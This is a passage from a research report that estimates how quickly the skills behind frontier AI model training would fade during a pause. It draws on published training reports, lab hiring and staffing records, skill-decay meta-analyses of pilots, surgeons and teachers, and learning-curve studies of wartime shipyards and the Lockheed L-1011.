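Software now does much of what OPT's engineers did by hand. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 chips, but only three needed significant manual work. Hardware failures still disrupt training elsewhere. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025), from China, gives an average of four days between failures of the core hardware, and the longest uninterrupted stretch of training was 12 days. Automatic recovery codifies knowledge so that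 engineers can use it without understanding it, but fewer of them may then learn what to do when it fails.

The fullest record so far is probably *K2-Horizon*, whose developers released 380 checkpoints, logs of 58 training runs, 17 code repositories and 21.6 terabytes of training data. But even a complete recipe doesn't guarantee a smooth run. The 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter models trained on the same text in the same order, with settings the team scaled together. The smaller model's run went back past its latest checkpoint 43 times, once by 22,124 steps, while the larger model's went back only 13 times. Someone who copied the recipe for a model of a new size would have little idea how much trouble to expect.

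Recent Chinese reports cover larger models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the learning rate, batch size and many other settings for a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek's engineers found that returning to a checkpoint didn't stop loss spikes from recurring. They linked the spikes to extreme values in the layers that send each token to a few specialised parts of the network, and published two remedies.

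One remedy limits the extreme values, for instance by keeping one set of numbers between −10 and 10. An engineer could copy that in minutes. The other uses slightly out-of-date parameters to decide where each token goes. If θ(t) stands for the model's parameters at step t, then

main calculation: θ(t)

choice of where to send each token: θ(t − Δt)

The software turns this mode on after a spike and later turns it off. DeepSeek's description of the method doesn't include the delay Δt or how long the mode should stay on, so a reader would have to find both by experiment.

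Some knowledge is missing from the record because nobody has it. DeepSeek's engineers say they don't fully understand why their remedies for loss spikes work, and *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists the cause of spikes in large runs as an open problem. *Kimi K2* (2025), from Moonshot, describes another remedy and reports no spikes in training on 15.5 trillion tokens. Engineers restarting after a long gap could also use these methods without knowing why they work, as long as their models and chips were similar enough.

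Developers learn from each other's reports. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), about a South Korean model, cites reports by Google's Gemma team and Moonshot as the basis for some of the model's design. Its developers, who planned to train it for about 75 days on 1,024 chips, still had to test what they read, and they dropped one promising method because it behaved unreliably in trial runs. The K2 Team took the basic dimensions of three of its models from Alibaba's Qwen 3. Teaching material is spreading too. Course slides from Argonne National Laboratory (2026), a US government laboratory, rank the ways of splitting a model across chips by how painful they are to use.

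The leading American companies reveal far less. OpenAI left the model's size, hardware and training method out of its 2023 report on GPT-4. But the published know-how isn't far behind the models the public can use. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored close to the Western frontier models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on popular benchmarks in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). Moonshot then released the model's parameters, a technical report and part of the software behind it.

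### One failure, from symptom to repair

Hugging Face restarted the training of SmolLM3 after a trillion tokens and has published both what went wrong and how it fixed the problem, so the case is a good test of how much a reader can learn from written instructions.

SmolLM3 didn't fit in the memory of one chip during training, so the engineers split it across pairs of chips, with each chip holding part of the model's larger tables of parameters. Training looked healthy for two days, with the loss falling and test scores rising. But at around a trillion tokens, the 3-billion-parameter model was doing worse than the older 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 had at the same stage, even though its larger size and better data should have put it ahead.

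The engineers had already tested every change to the design and the data, so they suspected the training software. The most obvious difference they hadn't tested on its own was that SmolLM3 was split across chips, while SmolLM2 had fitted on one. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with SmolLM3's setup, once split across chips and once whole, and the split version was consistently worse.

By comparing the parameters of the two versions, they found the cause. Before training, software fills a model with random numbers, which it generates from a starting value called a seed. Both chips in each pair were using the same seed, so the two parts of the model began with related numbers when they should have been independent. The repair adds each chip's position in its pair, r (0 or 1), to the original seed s:

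before: seed = s

after: seed = s + r

The engineers found and fixed the bug within a day of noticing the poor scores. They then repeated the comparison, and the split and whole models matched.

A reader could now repeat this repair in minutes, since Hugging Face names the file and prints the changed lines. Finding a different bug would be harder. The engineers noticed this one only because they had SmolLM2's results from the same stage of training, and they found it quickly because they knew what they had and hadn't tested. The guide recommends both habits, so a careful reader could adopt them, but no guide can list every bug a reader might encounter.

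Solving an earlier problem in the same project depended more on memory. After the engineers replaced the program that feeds text to the model, the loss became noisier. This reminded them of a bug from a few years before, when their software had shuffled documents but not the passages within a batch. They checked the new program and found that it was reading the passages of each document in order, so one long, low-quality file could fill a whole batch. People who had never seen the earlier bug would probably have taken longer to find the cause. Hugging Face has now documented this bug too, but that will help other teams only if they run into a similar one.

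All this trial and error takes a lot of computing time, even for a team that has trained several models before. Tests and debugging for SmolLM3 used over 160,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), more than half as much as the final run, according to *What training a world-class LLM looks like*, a blog post about the guide. That is about 17 days of work for all 384 of the project's chips. A team without experience would presumably need more time.

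### What companies buy when they hire from rivals

The 36Kr article on the high pay for people who know a rival's recipe, carried by 华尔街见闻, names some of them. Zhou Chang led work at Alibaba on pretraining models that handle both images and text, and joined ByteDance in the second half of 2024. ByteDance's models of this kind then improved quickly, and 36Kr calls Zhou's work the foundation of Seedance, ByteDance's successful video model. Cheng Ye'an, a core contributor to two of Zhipu's models, moved to Moonshot in 2026 and worked on training Kimi K3 to write software, which was one of Zhipu's strengths.

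A full experiment on a large model can cost tens of millions of yuan, or even more than 100 million, so avoiding one failed experiment can save a company more than it pays a researcher over several years.

These examples are suggestive, but they come from industry insiders. ByteDance also had plenty of money and chips, so it might have caught up without Zhou, though later. And Zhou may have contributed mainly talent, which would have been valuable at any company.

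Secret knowledge is different from tacit knowledge, though the word "recipe" covers both. A model's size and the proportions of its training data are easy to write down, and companies keep them private because they are valuable. 36Kr reports that some job candidates tell rivals in interviews how their teams work. Anything a candidate can explain in an interview could also go in a document. The distinction would matter after a long halt. Company files could preserve secret methods after everyone who used them had gone, provided somebody kept the files and let the new engineers read them, but they could not preserve tacit knowledge such as a feel for which problems are serious.

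ByteDance's change of leadership is better evidence that practical experience matters. Zhu Wenjia, an experienced engineer with a background in search, recommendations and advertising, took charge of the Seed group without having built a large model. In 2025 ByteDance brought in Wu Yonghui, a former vice-president of research at Google DeepMind who had worked on its Gemini models. 36Kr concluded that training large models takes someone who has done it before. This is only one case, judged with hindsight.

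### How long newcomers took

How long new organisations took to reach the frontier is a more direct measure of how hard the skills are to learn. DeepSeek is probably the most useful example, because so many of its staff trained in China. The company started in 2023 and in January 2025 released R1, a reasoning model that competed with OpenAI's best public models.

Stanford HAI, a university institute that helped study DeepSeek's staff, counts more than 200 researchers at the company, over half of whom never left China for their education. Johnston and Zegart report in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* that only 24 per cent of the researchers had ties to the United States, and 63 per cent of those had spent just one year there.

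DeepSeek's staff were not beginners, however. The 31 people in its key team averaged over 1,500 citations each. A few famous papers can inflate an average, but Johnston and Zegart's later update, *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, still gives a median of roughly 700. Citations show that people have done influential research, but they are weak evidence of experience running thousands of chips. DeepSeek had some help with running chips too, because it grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that already operated large AI computing clusters. Its staff are best described as capable researchers and engineers who taught themselves frontier training, with a few veterans at most.

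xAI relied much more on veterans. Elon Musk announced the company in July 2023 with 11 co-founders, most of whom had worked at Google, DeepMind or OpenAI. It released Grok-3, the model with the largest training run on Epoch AI's list, in February 2025, about 19 months later.

Moonshot drew on both experienced people and published work. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, had researched language models in the United States before starting the company in 2023. Hugging Face reports that Kimi K2 built on the published design of DeepSeek's V3 model, and Moonshot later hired from Zhipu. The company took a little over three years to produce Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to its announcement, Kimi (2026).

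Founding dates can also make newcomers look faster than they were. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) set up its Institute of Foundation Models in May 2025, according to Middle East AI News, and announced the K2-Horizon models 16 months later, on 3 September 2026 (MBZUAI, 2026). But the first K2 model came out in 2024, and most of the people who trained K2-Horizon's predecessor stayed on for the new project.

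| Organisation | Start | Team | Earlier experience | Comparable model | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2023 | Over 200 researchers, 31 of them in the key team | Mostly researchers trained in China | R1, January 2025 | About 1.5 years |
| xAI | July 2023 | 12 founders, including Musk | Mostly veterans of leading laboratories | Grok-3, February 2025 | 19 months |
| Moonshot | 2023 | No reliable figure | Mixed, with later hires from rivals | Kimi K3, July 2026 | A little over 3 years |
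| Institute of Foundation Models | May 2025, but first K2 model in 2024 | 13 core people on pretraining methods and infrastructure | Staff who had trained smaller models | K2-Horizon, September 2026 (short of the frontier) | 16 months officially, over 2 years in practice |

None of these organisations has published what share of its hires had already worked on a frontier run, so the experience column relies on biographies. The times are also best cases, because the table omits newcomers that ran out of money or never got close to the frontier, and there were probably many more of these than the ones listed.

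### What if no veterans were left?

DeepSeek and xAI took about the same time, although only xAI began with a core of people from the leading laboratories. This suggests that capable researchers can learn most of the job from published work and their own experiments. The shrinking size of teams also supports this. Hugging Face recalls that dozens of people worked for a year to build BLOOM, including its software and data, and estimates that a model like Llama 3 would take two or three people today. Much of the difference comes from better tools, which are a kind of written knowledge.

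But two companies are a tiny sample, and xAI attempted a much larger run than DeepSeek did. DeepSeek could also learn informally from people who had worked elsewhere. Johnston and Zegart's updated list includes 80 researchers with some US affiliation, and they describe most of them as now in China with methods they had learned in America. So DeepSeek doesn't show that documents are enough. Nobody seems to have tried the cleaner test, which would give good engineers the published record and a large cluster, but no contact with anyone who had trained a large model.

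If the written record explains most of the newcomers' speed, a team with no veterans might need two or three years to regain the earlier level, provided the documents, software and suitable chips had all survived. It might need longer because today's newcomers can ask chip suppliers and developers of open software for help, and those people would be gone too. But a team restarting after a halt might also need less time, because it would only have to match a fixed target, while DeepSeek and xAI had to catch competitors that kept improving.

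If most of it is due to veterans, the team would have to repeat many of the failed experiments that veterans remember today. The field's original development gives a rough idea of how long that could take. It took less than six years to get from the 2017 transformer paper to GPT-4, and a little over nine to get to the models of late 2026. Those timelines aren't a firm upper limit, because the pioneers had rapidly growing budgets and better chips every few years, which a restarting team might lack. But the pioneers had no manual for training at this scale and no finished models to study. With the archives intact, it would be surprising if relearning the methods took longer than inventing them.

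## How fast does one person's skill fade without practice?

Many of the people who built today's frontier models would still be alive after a pause of ten or twenty years, but some would not have trained a large model in all that time. Their value to a restart would depend on how much they had forgotten and how quickly they could relearn it. Nobody seems to have measured either for AI engineers. The nearest evidence comes from medical trainees, pilots, teachers and people who studied a language at school. It suggests that people with little training lose much of a skill within a year or so, while people who practised for years lose it far more slowly.

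### What the experiments found

To measure how skill fades, researchers teach people a task, test them, wait, and test them again. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (Tatel and Ackerman, 2025) combined 1,344 such results from 457 reports. All the tasks involved physical movement, such as putting a golf ball or inserting a breathing tube.

Some of the studies counted errors and others measured seconds, so the results needed a common scale. An effect size provides one:

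effect size = (average score after the break − average score at the end of training) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread. Suppose trainees finish with an average of 70 marks and a standard deviation of 10. If their average falls to 60 after a break, the effect size is −1. After a loss of that size, someone who had been better than 90 per cent of newly trained people would be better than only 61 per cent of them, according to Tatel (2023), *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, the dissertation behind the 2025 paper.

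Performance fell by an average of 0.08 standard deviations a month on measures of accuracy, and by 0.06 on measures of speed or a mixture of the two. Tatel and Ackerman compared these losses with what people had gained in training. Half of the gain had gone after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 months for speed and 11 months for mixed measures. The dissertation's estimates show how the loss continues:

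| Time without practice | Accuracy gain left | Speed gain left | Mixed gain left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 52% | 72% | 61% |
| 12 months | 20% | 52% | 46% |
| 24 months | None | 12% | 16% |

The estimates assume that skill falls in a straight line, which can't be right for long. The line implies that accuracy falls by 2.12 standard deviations after two years, but training had raised it by only 1.49, so people would end up less accurate than beginners. The decline presumably slows eventually, but the studies are too short to show when. Of the 493 breaks in Tatel's main analysis, 44 per cent were shorter than a week and only 14 breaks were longer than a year. Tatel excluded two studies with breaks of five and ten years because they would have distorted the line.

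The length of the break also explained only 5 to 15 per cent of the variation between results. A half-life of 6.5 or 13 months is therefore an average over very different tasks and people, and it would be a mistake to apply it to an unfamiliar job without considering what the job involves.

The other main meta-analysis, by Arthur and colleagues (1998), is smaller, with 189 data points from 53 articles, but it includes purely mental tasks. According to Tatel, the loss grew from almost nothing within a day to 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year. The last figure is shaky because a table in the dissertation puts it at 1.27 and shows that it comes from only three data points. Losses averaged 1.15 standard deviations on mental tasks and 0.75 on physical ones. But some of the mental tasks, such as memorising nonsense syllables, have little in common with diagnosing a faulty training run.

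Both meta-analyses may understate the loss, because people start to relearn a task during the test. In 378 of the 1,352 results in Tatel's dissertation, people did better after the break than before it, mostly when the break was a week or less. In *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (2024), 150 people returned to air traffic control and memory tasks after a month, and the apparent loss depended on how the researchers measured and analysed it.

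### Would AI engineers forget as fast?

Training a frontier model is mostly mental work, which Arthur and colleagues' evidence gives us reason to expect people to forget faster. Tatel's results also give reasons to expect slower forgetting. The monthly loss of accuracy was 0.11 standard deviations smaller on real-world tasks than on laboratory ones, and people generally retained complex tasks better than simple ones. These two effects are hard to separate because real-world tasks tend to be more complex. However, *Surgery and technical skill decay*, a review of research on surgeons, found that the quickest reported loss, after 11 weeks, was on difficult and moderately difficult keyhole-surgery tasks.

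The amount of practice probably matters more than the type of task. Most people in these experiments trained only briefly, whereas an engineer who has worked on several frontier runs has years of experience. *The Doing* (Gawron, 2019), a survey of skill research for the US research organisation MITRE, cites a 1972 review that found the main predictor of how much people retain is how well they perform at the end of training. Even beginners can retain more than the average. After a year, the trainees in *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training* had kept 76 per cent of their gain in speed and 68 per cent of their reduction in errors, although the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from 25 to 92 per cent.

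Pilots are a closer match for AI engineers because they train for a long time and must react to rare faults. Gawron describes a 1973 experiment in which 15 naval aviators made simulated landings on an aircraft carrier. Those who hadn't flown for a year did slightly worse than those who were still flying, but a second year away made no further difference. With only 15 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

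Another, less encouraging study in Gawron's survey tested people on instrument flying after 120 days. They had lost more of the set procedures, especially those for emergencies, than of the ability to control the aircraft. The equivalent in AI would be an engineer who can still set up a training run but has become slow to work out why it is failing. That would be a serious loss, because a team most needs an expert when something fails.

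People who study a subject for several years can remember it for the rest of their lives. Bahrick (1984), in *Semantic memory content in permastore*, tested 733 people who had learned Spanish at school up to 50 years before. Most had barely used it since, and the level they had originally reached predicted how much they retained throughout the 50 years. Bahrick later tested more than 1,000 people on algebra, some of whom had taken their course 74 years earlier. *Do Students Remember What They Learn in School?*, an article from the American Federation of Teachers, concludes from that study that reviewing a subject over several years seems to fix it in memory permanently. The University of York's *Knowledge of foreign languages lasts a lifetime, new research shows* (2022) reports that people who had taken their last French exam 50 years earlier did as well as recent students.

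These studies tested vocabulary, grammar and algebra, which are codified knowledge. Recognising a Spanish verb is much easier than holding a conversation. Similarly, a former run lead might remember what a loss spike is but no longer be able to judge which ones are dangerous.

### How quickly lost skills come back

Forgetting would matter less if experts could relearn quickly, and there is fairly good evidence that they can. In one early experiment that Tatel describes, a researcher learned to type by practicing daily for five months, then tested how fast the skill came back after 25 years and again after 50, at over 80 years old. In early studies like this one, people usually did worse at first than when they had stopped, but they relearned the skill faster than they had first learned it.

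The 1972 review cited by Gawron found that people typically regained their old level in fewer than half the practice attempts they had originally needed. Commercial pilots whose proficiency had slipped since they qualified needed 25 minutes of instruction on the ground and an hour and a half in the air to regain it. Private pilots, who generally have less training, needed 50 minutes on the ground and two and a half hours in the air.

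A pilot can practise several landings in an afternoon, but a large AI training run lasts for weeks or months. If a run lead learned the job over four runs and needed half as many to relearn it, relearning could easily take a year. Practising on smaller runs, old logs and deliberately created faults should shorten this, though nobody knows by how much.

### What happens to people who stop working

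Studies of careers cover longer breaks than most experiments, but they can mislead because people who are less good at their jobs tend to spend more time out of work. Dinerstein, Megalokonomou and Yannelis (2022), in *Human Capital Depreciation and Returns to Experience*, addressed this problem using data from Greece, where education graduates joined a waiting list for teaching jobs in order of the date of their degree. Small differences in that date could change how long a teacher waited, and were often due to chance, such as a delay in arranging an oral exam.

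Dinerstein and colleagues found that an extra year without formal employment lowered the test scores of a teacher's future students by 0.05 standard deviations. Part of that drop came from missing a year of experience rather than losing existing skills. After separating the two, they estimated that inexperienced teachers lost 4.3 per cent of their skill a year. Their estimate for more experienced teachers was much higher, at 17.2 per cent, but less precise.

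If a person loses the same fraction d every year, the share left after t years is:

share left = (1 − d)^t

If skill fades by 4.3 per cent a year, 92 per cent of it remains after two years, 64 per cent after ten and 42 per cent after twenty. At 17.2 per cent a year, 69, 15 and 2 per cent remain. The rate probably doesn't stay constant for that long, but the calculation shows how much the remaining skill depends on it. Other economists' estimates also vary widely. Those that Dinerstein and colleagues list include 6 to 8 per cent in one model and 31 per cent for white-collar workers who change industries.

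A drop in pay is a poor measure of lost skill. Cohen, Johnston and Lindner (2025), in *Skill Depreciation during Unemployment*, followed unemployed German workers and found that those who were out of work longer earned less when they returned, but their scores on a wide range of cognitive and other skills did not fall. Employers may offer less to people who have been unemployed for a long time. The tests covered general abilities, however, so the workers could still have lost specialised skills.

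Most research on skill decay in health care has tested novices or recent graduates, according to the review *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*. Experienced doctors who return to medicine after a break would be a better comparison for a retired AI specialist. Among practitioners who were still working, the loss varied with the task. Emergency airway and defibrillation skills declined four to six months after training, but skill at inserting catheters for kidney dialysis didn't decline until after a year. Longer breaks generally meant greater losses, though the size of the loss differed between studies. One found that trainee orthopaedic surgeons had completely lost a shoulder-surgery skill after six months without using it, while another found that anaesthetists had kept 80 per cent of their emergency airway skills.

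### Forgetting and going out of date

Expertise can lose value because the expert forgets a skill or because the skill is no longer useful. The second process, obsolescence, is fast in computing. *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (Deming and Noray, 2020) compared millions of job advertisements from 2007 and 2019. In 2019, 47 per cent of advertisements for computer and mathematical jobs asked for at least one skill that had been absent or at least 20 times rarer in 2007. Meanwhile, 16 per cent of the 2007 advertisements listed a skill that had disappeared or become at least five times rarer by 2019.

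One obsolete skill rarely makes a whole career worthless, since the average job advertisement listed nine skills. Deming and Noray cite Flash, a web animation tool. Demand for Flash programmers collapsed after Apple announced it would stop supporting the software, but their wages didn't fall because they quickly learned other tools.

A simple way to combine the two kinds of loss is:

usable skill = share remembered × share still current

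If nobody may train a more capable model, the methods behind the last frontier models remain the best available. An engineer's knowledge would therefore go out of date more slowly during such a pause than during an ordinary career break, though they would still forget some of it. Suppose, for illustration, that an engineer remembers 60 per cent of what they knew. After an ordinary break, half of that might still be current, leaving them 30 per cent of their original skill to use. After a pause, 90 per cent of it might still be current, leaving them 54 per cent.

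The teachers in the Greek study worked with the same curriculum and technology throughout, so Dinerstein and colleagues describe what they measured as skill loss rather than obsolescence. This makes the study especially relevant to a pause in AI development, although a pause might not hold the technology as constant. Chips, networks and programming tools could keep changing for other uses, and an engineer's knowledge of clusters would then become outdated faster than their knowledge of how to choose training data.

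### What practice would a pause allow?

How fast a person's skill fades during a pause would depend on which kinds of training the pause banned. A ban only on training above 10^25 operations would still allow K2-Horizon's 32-billion-parameter run, which used just under half that much. Engineers could keep preparing data, choosing settings and dealing with loss spikes. A ban on training language models of any size would leave much less work, perhaps running existing models for users, scientific supercomputing and other kinds of machine learning. Either ban would keep some systems engineers in practice, but the stricter one would give optimisation specialists and reinforcement-learning researchers far less to do.

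Occasional practice seems to help a good deal. In Tatel's analysis, people who had some chance to use a skill during the break lost 0.06 standard deviations less accuracy a month than people who had none, which is a large difference when the average loss is 0.08. There was no clear benefit for speed. The practice may not need to be frequent. In *Maintenance of Foreign Language Vocabulary and the Spacing Effect* (1993), people who relearned foreign words in 13 sessions held 56 days apart remembered about as many as they did after 26 sessions held 14 days apart. But the study had only four subjects, and memorising words is very different from running a cluster.

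It is less clear whether practising part of a job preserves the rest. In the experiments Gawron surveyed, practising the parts separately worked best for a step-by-step procedure, while practising the whole task worked best for following a moving target. Running a frontier training job is a bit like both. Small runs would give people plenty of practice with procedures, but they wouldn't reproduce the faults that appear only when thousands of chips work together.

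A 1967 study of 176 military pilots compared those with regular flying duties to those who flew only to stay proficient. The second group had more weaknesses in everything from take-off to navigation and landing, and the weaknesses were more common among pilots who had flown only to stay proficient for at least two years. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the result fits the idea that light practice slows the loss of skill without stopping it.

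### How much an expert might keep

The table gives three assumptions about a specialist who has worked on several frontier runs over a number of years. Each percentage is the share of their expertise they could use on their first day back, before any retraining, if the field had not changed.

| Assumption | After 2 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Practice during the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
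| Low retention | 50% | 20% | 10% | None |
| Middle retention | 80% | 50% | 35% | Occasional related work |
| High retention | 90% | 75% | 65% | Regular small training runs |

The two-year figures have some support from data. They assume more retention than the experiments with beginners found, and the middle figure lies between the results of applying the two Greek rates for two years. The ten- and twenty-year figures are judgements. In the low case, skill falls quickly at first and then more slowly, which avoids the near-total loss that a constant 17.2 per cent a year would produce. The high case assumes that expertise levels off as school Spanish and algebra seem to, which is optimistic for tacit knowledge because the tests of those subjects hardly measured it.

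A run lead who has kept 50 per cent of their skill might still know how to plan a run and which mistakes to avoid, but be too slow to take charge in an emergency. In the middle case, retraining might take a few weeks after two years away, several months after ten and a year or more after twenty. These times are guesses, informed by the finding that people usually need fewer than half of their original practice attempts to relearn a skill. Someone who needed a year of retraining would no longer count as part of the expertise pool, but would probably still be ready sooner than a newcomer.

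## How fast do teams and companies forget?

A company can lose know-how even if none of its employees forgets anything, because people leave, teams break up and tools wear out. Economists use the term "organisational forgetting" for the loss of productive know-how when output stops or staff leave. The best measurements come from factories that recorded how many hours of labour went into each ship or aircraft. Later studies estimate that a company loses between none and about half of its experience in a year, though an early study of shipyards estimated a far higher loss.

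### The learning curve, with and without forgetting

In 1936 T. P. Wright reported that aircraft took less labour to build as the total number built went up. Hirschmann (1964), in *Profit from the Learning Curve*, gives the usual example: the eighth plane takes 80 per cent as much labour as the fourth, and the hundredth 80 per cent as much as the fiftieth. Engineers call this an 80 per cent learning curve:

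labour for unit number X = A × X^(−b)

Here, *a* is the labour for the first unit, and *b* sets how fast labour falls. For an 80 per cent curve, *b* is about 0.32. If the first unit takes 100 hours, the second takes 80, the fourth 64 and the eighth 51. Labour falls partly because workers gain practice. *A Comparison of Two Methods for Predicting Loss of Learning* (Burns, 1976) also lists better production methods, more effective purchasing, simpler designs and what managers learn.

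In this basic version, a plane built ten years ago counts as much as one built last month. To allow for forgetting, economists replace the running total with a stock of experience, E, which shrinks every month and grows with output:

E(t) = d × E(t−1) + output(t−1)

labour per unit = A × E^(−b)

Here d is the share of experience that the company keeps from one month to the next. Suppose a company on an 80 per cent curve keeps 96 per cent a month and then makes nothing for two years:

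experience left = 0.96^24 ≈ 38 per cent

labour per unit = 0.96^(−24 × 0.32) ≈ 1.37 times the earlier level

The next unit would therefore take about 37 per cent more labour than before the halt. Both inputs are illustrative, because the 96 per cent comes from a single airliner and the 80 per cent curve is a rule of thumb.

The formula gives odd results over longer periods. A factory that makes one unit a month can never have more than 25 units of experience, because at that point it loses 4 per cent, or one unit, every month. Ten years without output would reduce the 25 to about 0.2, and the next unit would then need about 70 per cent more labour than the first one the factory ever built. That can't be right if any drawings or tools survive. The formula also leaves out how quickly people relearn. After a two-year halt, the factory would need 17 months of normal output to regain half the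 experience it had lost.

### What the factory records show

Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple concluded in 1990 that American shipyards in the Second World War lost 15 to 25 per cent of their know-how a month, according to *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, a blog post that quotes the researcher César Hidalgo. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007), Thompson re-examined wartime shipbuilding using records from the US National Archives and found much slower forgetting, which "may well be zero". Hidalgo puts Thompson's estimate at 3 to 6 per cent a month and adds that an idle yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year. That is true at 6 per cent, but at 3 per cent it would take nearly two years.

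Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), studied the L-1011, an airliner that Lockheed built between 1970 and 1984. Output varied between 4 and 42 planes a year, which makes forgetting easier to detect. The labour needed fell to 226,000 hours for the 112th plane, about a sixth of what the first had taken, then rose again even though Lockheed was still gaining experience. A basic learning curve fitted the first 112 planes well but the later ones badly. Benkard found that neither a strike nor the cost of changing the pace of production explained the rise. A model in which Lockheed kept 96 per cent of its experience each month, or 61 per cent a year, fitted almost perfectly once it also allowed for the introduction of a new version of the plane.

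The table applies each estimate to a complete halt and assumes an 80 per cent curve throughout.

| Estimate | Lost per month | Left after 1 year | Left after 2 years | Extra labour per unit after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argote, Beckman and Epple, ships | 15–25% | 3–14% | 0.1–2% | 250–820% |
| Benkard, L-1011 | 4% | 61% | 38% | 37% |
| Thompson, ships, as quoted by Hidalgo | 3–6% | 48–69% | 23–48% | 27–61% |
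| Thompson, ships, lowest case | 0% | 100% | 100% | None |

The highest figures are hard to believe for a long halt. The shipyards had cut their building time about eightfold, so a ninefold rise in labour would leave them worse off than when they started. The last column also depends heavily on the learning curve. Benkard found faster learning at Lockheed, where labour fell about 36 per cent with each doubling of experience. At that rate, a two-year halt would add about 85 per cent to the labour for each plane, rather than 37 per cent.

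Lockheed kept building the L-1011 throughout those years, although output fell and then recovered, so applying the 4 per cent to a complete halt is an extrapolation.

### Why the estimates differ

Part of the difference is statistical, because learning and forgetting are hard to separate when output is steady. Benkard notes that the same records could fit either a company that learns at 20 per cent and forgets nothing or one that learns at 25 per cent and forgets 5 per cent.

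Changes of product can also look like forgetting. If a yard switches to an unfamiliar ship, it needs more hours per ship even though everyone remembers how to build the old one. Thompson's records were detailed enough to allow for this. At Lockheed, the L-1011-500 had a shorter fuselage and two fewer doors than earlier versions, and Benkard estimated that only about 70 per cent of experience with those versions carried over to it. The first one took roughly 25 per cent more labour than an older version would have. When Benkard treated all the versions as one product, his estimate of how much experience Lockheed kept over a year fell from 61 to 55 per cent.

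Even a modest redesign can disrupt production, because the factory may need new tools and parts that arrive late. *Trouble With the Curve* (Johnstone, 2025) cites a General Dynamics training package from the early 1970s that attributed lost learning to the return of problems that come with anything new.

Staff turnover probably explains a lot of the forgetting at Lockheed. Under the company's union contract, senior workers whose jobs disappeared could take junior workers' jobs, and filling a single vacancy could move as many as ten people. Lockheed then had to retrain people who had never left the company. In *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, David and Brachet used records from ambulance companies to compare turnover with the fading of individual skills, and found that turnover contributed twice as much to forgetting.

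The worldwide pool of expertise shrinks when skills fade, but not when people move between rivals. If the same two-to-one split applied at Lockheed, which is only a guess, fading skills would account for a loss of about 1.3 per cent a month. About 72 per cent of the know-how would then remain after two years, which is between the low and middle assumptions for individual experts.

Some of the extra cost may not come from forgetting. *The cost of production breaks* (1987) gives a mathematical model in which unit cost jumps after a break even though nobody has forgotten anything. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is Forgetting a Problem* describes two economists who worked at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas in the 1980s. They questioned whether workers forget when production slows, or whether other disruptions on the assembly line raise costs. These objections make the lower estimates more credible,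 though a company restarting production has to pay for the disruption whatever its cause.

### How cost estimators price a break

George Anderlohr, who had worked in US defence contracting, published a practical method in 1969. He defined a production break as the time between finishing one order and starting another for identical units. By this definition, a small workshop can have a break without losing any staff. If the people who make circuit boards have all moved to final assembly when a new order arrives, the workshop has to set up the circuit-board line again.

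The method divides know-how into five parts. An estimator gives each part a weight, judges what share of it the company has lost, and adds up the results. The cost-estimating guide from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending, includes a worked example in the chapter *Production Rate Effects and Breaks in Production*. *A Second Generation Upgrade to Anderlohr's Retrograde Method for Broken Learning* (Miller 2019) describes the same five parts, and Miller's slides contain a second set of scores. The last column of the table suggests where each part would be found in an AI company.

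| Part of know-how | GAO: weight × share lost | Miller: weight × share lost | Nearest equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' skills | 30% × 51% | 25% × 75% | Specialists in data, networking and post-training |
| Supervisors' skills | 20% × 19% | 20% × 20% | Run leads |
| Continuity of the production line | 20% × 50% | 20% × 50% | A working cluster and a team used to running it |
| Tooling | 15% × 5% | 15% × 25% | Training and monitoring software |
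| Methods | 15% × 7% | 20% × 50% | Recipes, logs and manuals |
| Total lost | 30.9% | 46.5% | |

The next step is to turn the loss into hours:

hours after the break = hours expected without a break + share lost × hours saved so far

Suppose a factory has made ten units on an 80 per cent learning curve, and the first took 100 hours. The tenth took 52 hours less than the first, and without a break in production the eleventh would take 46. If a break wipes out 30.9 per cent of that 52-hour saving, the eleventh takes about 62 hours. With a loss of 45 per cent, which Miller uses as an example, it takes about 70, as much as the third unit took. Estimators call this the retrograde method because the factory moves back up its learning curve.

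In GAO's example, a six-month break adds 35 per cent to the hours. The forgetting formula with 96 per cent kept each month would add only 8 per cent. A higher figure makes sense because Anderlohr's method covers setting up the line again as well as forgetting, but the scores are illustrative and rest on judgement. Miller also points out that the method assumes the factory will learn at the same rate after the break, which may be wrong if a different contractor takes over.

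Losing continuity doesn't always do much harm. Benkard reports that Lockheed moved production of its P-3 patrol aircraft twice. The move in the middle of production was disastrous, but the move between two production runs had little effect.

### What happens when a team stops practising

None of these methods measures teamwork directly. *A Comparison of Individual and Team Skill Acquisition, Retention (Decay), and Reacquisition* (Arthur, Naber and colleagues, 2024) found 67 papers on individual skill decay from 2012 to mid-2024 and only three on teams. In its own experiment, 81 students in 27 teams of three learned to respond to a simulated explosion on an oil rig. In team missions, each student controlled the rig workers, the helicopters or the boats, while in individual missions one student controlled all three. Training took five hours over two days, and the students came back an average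 of 73 days later.

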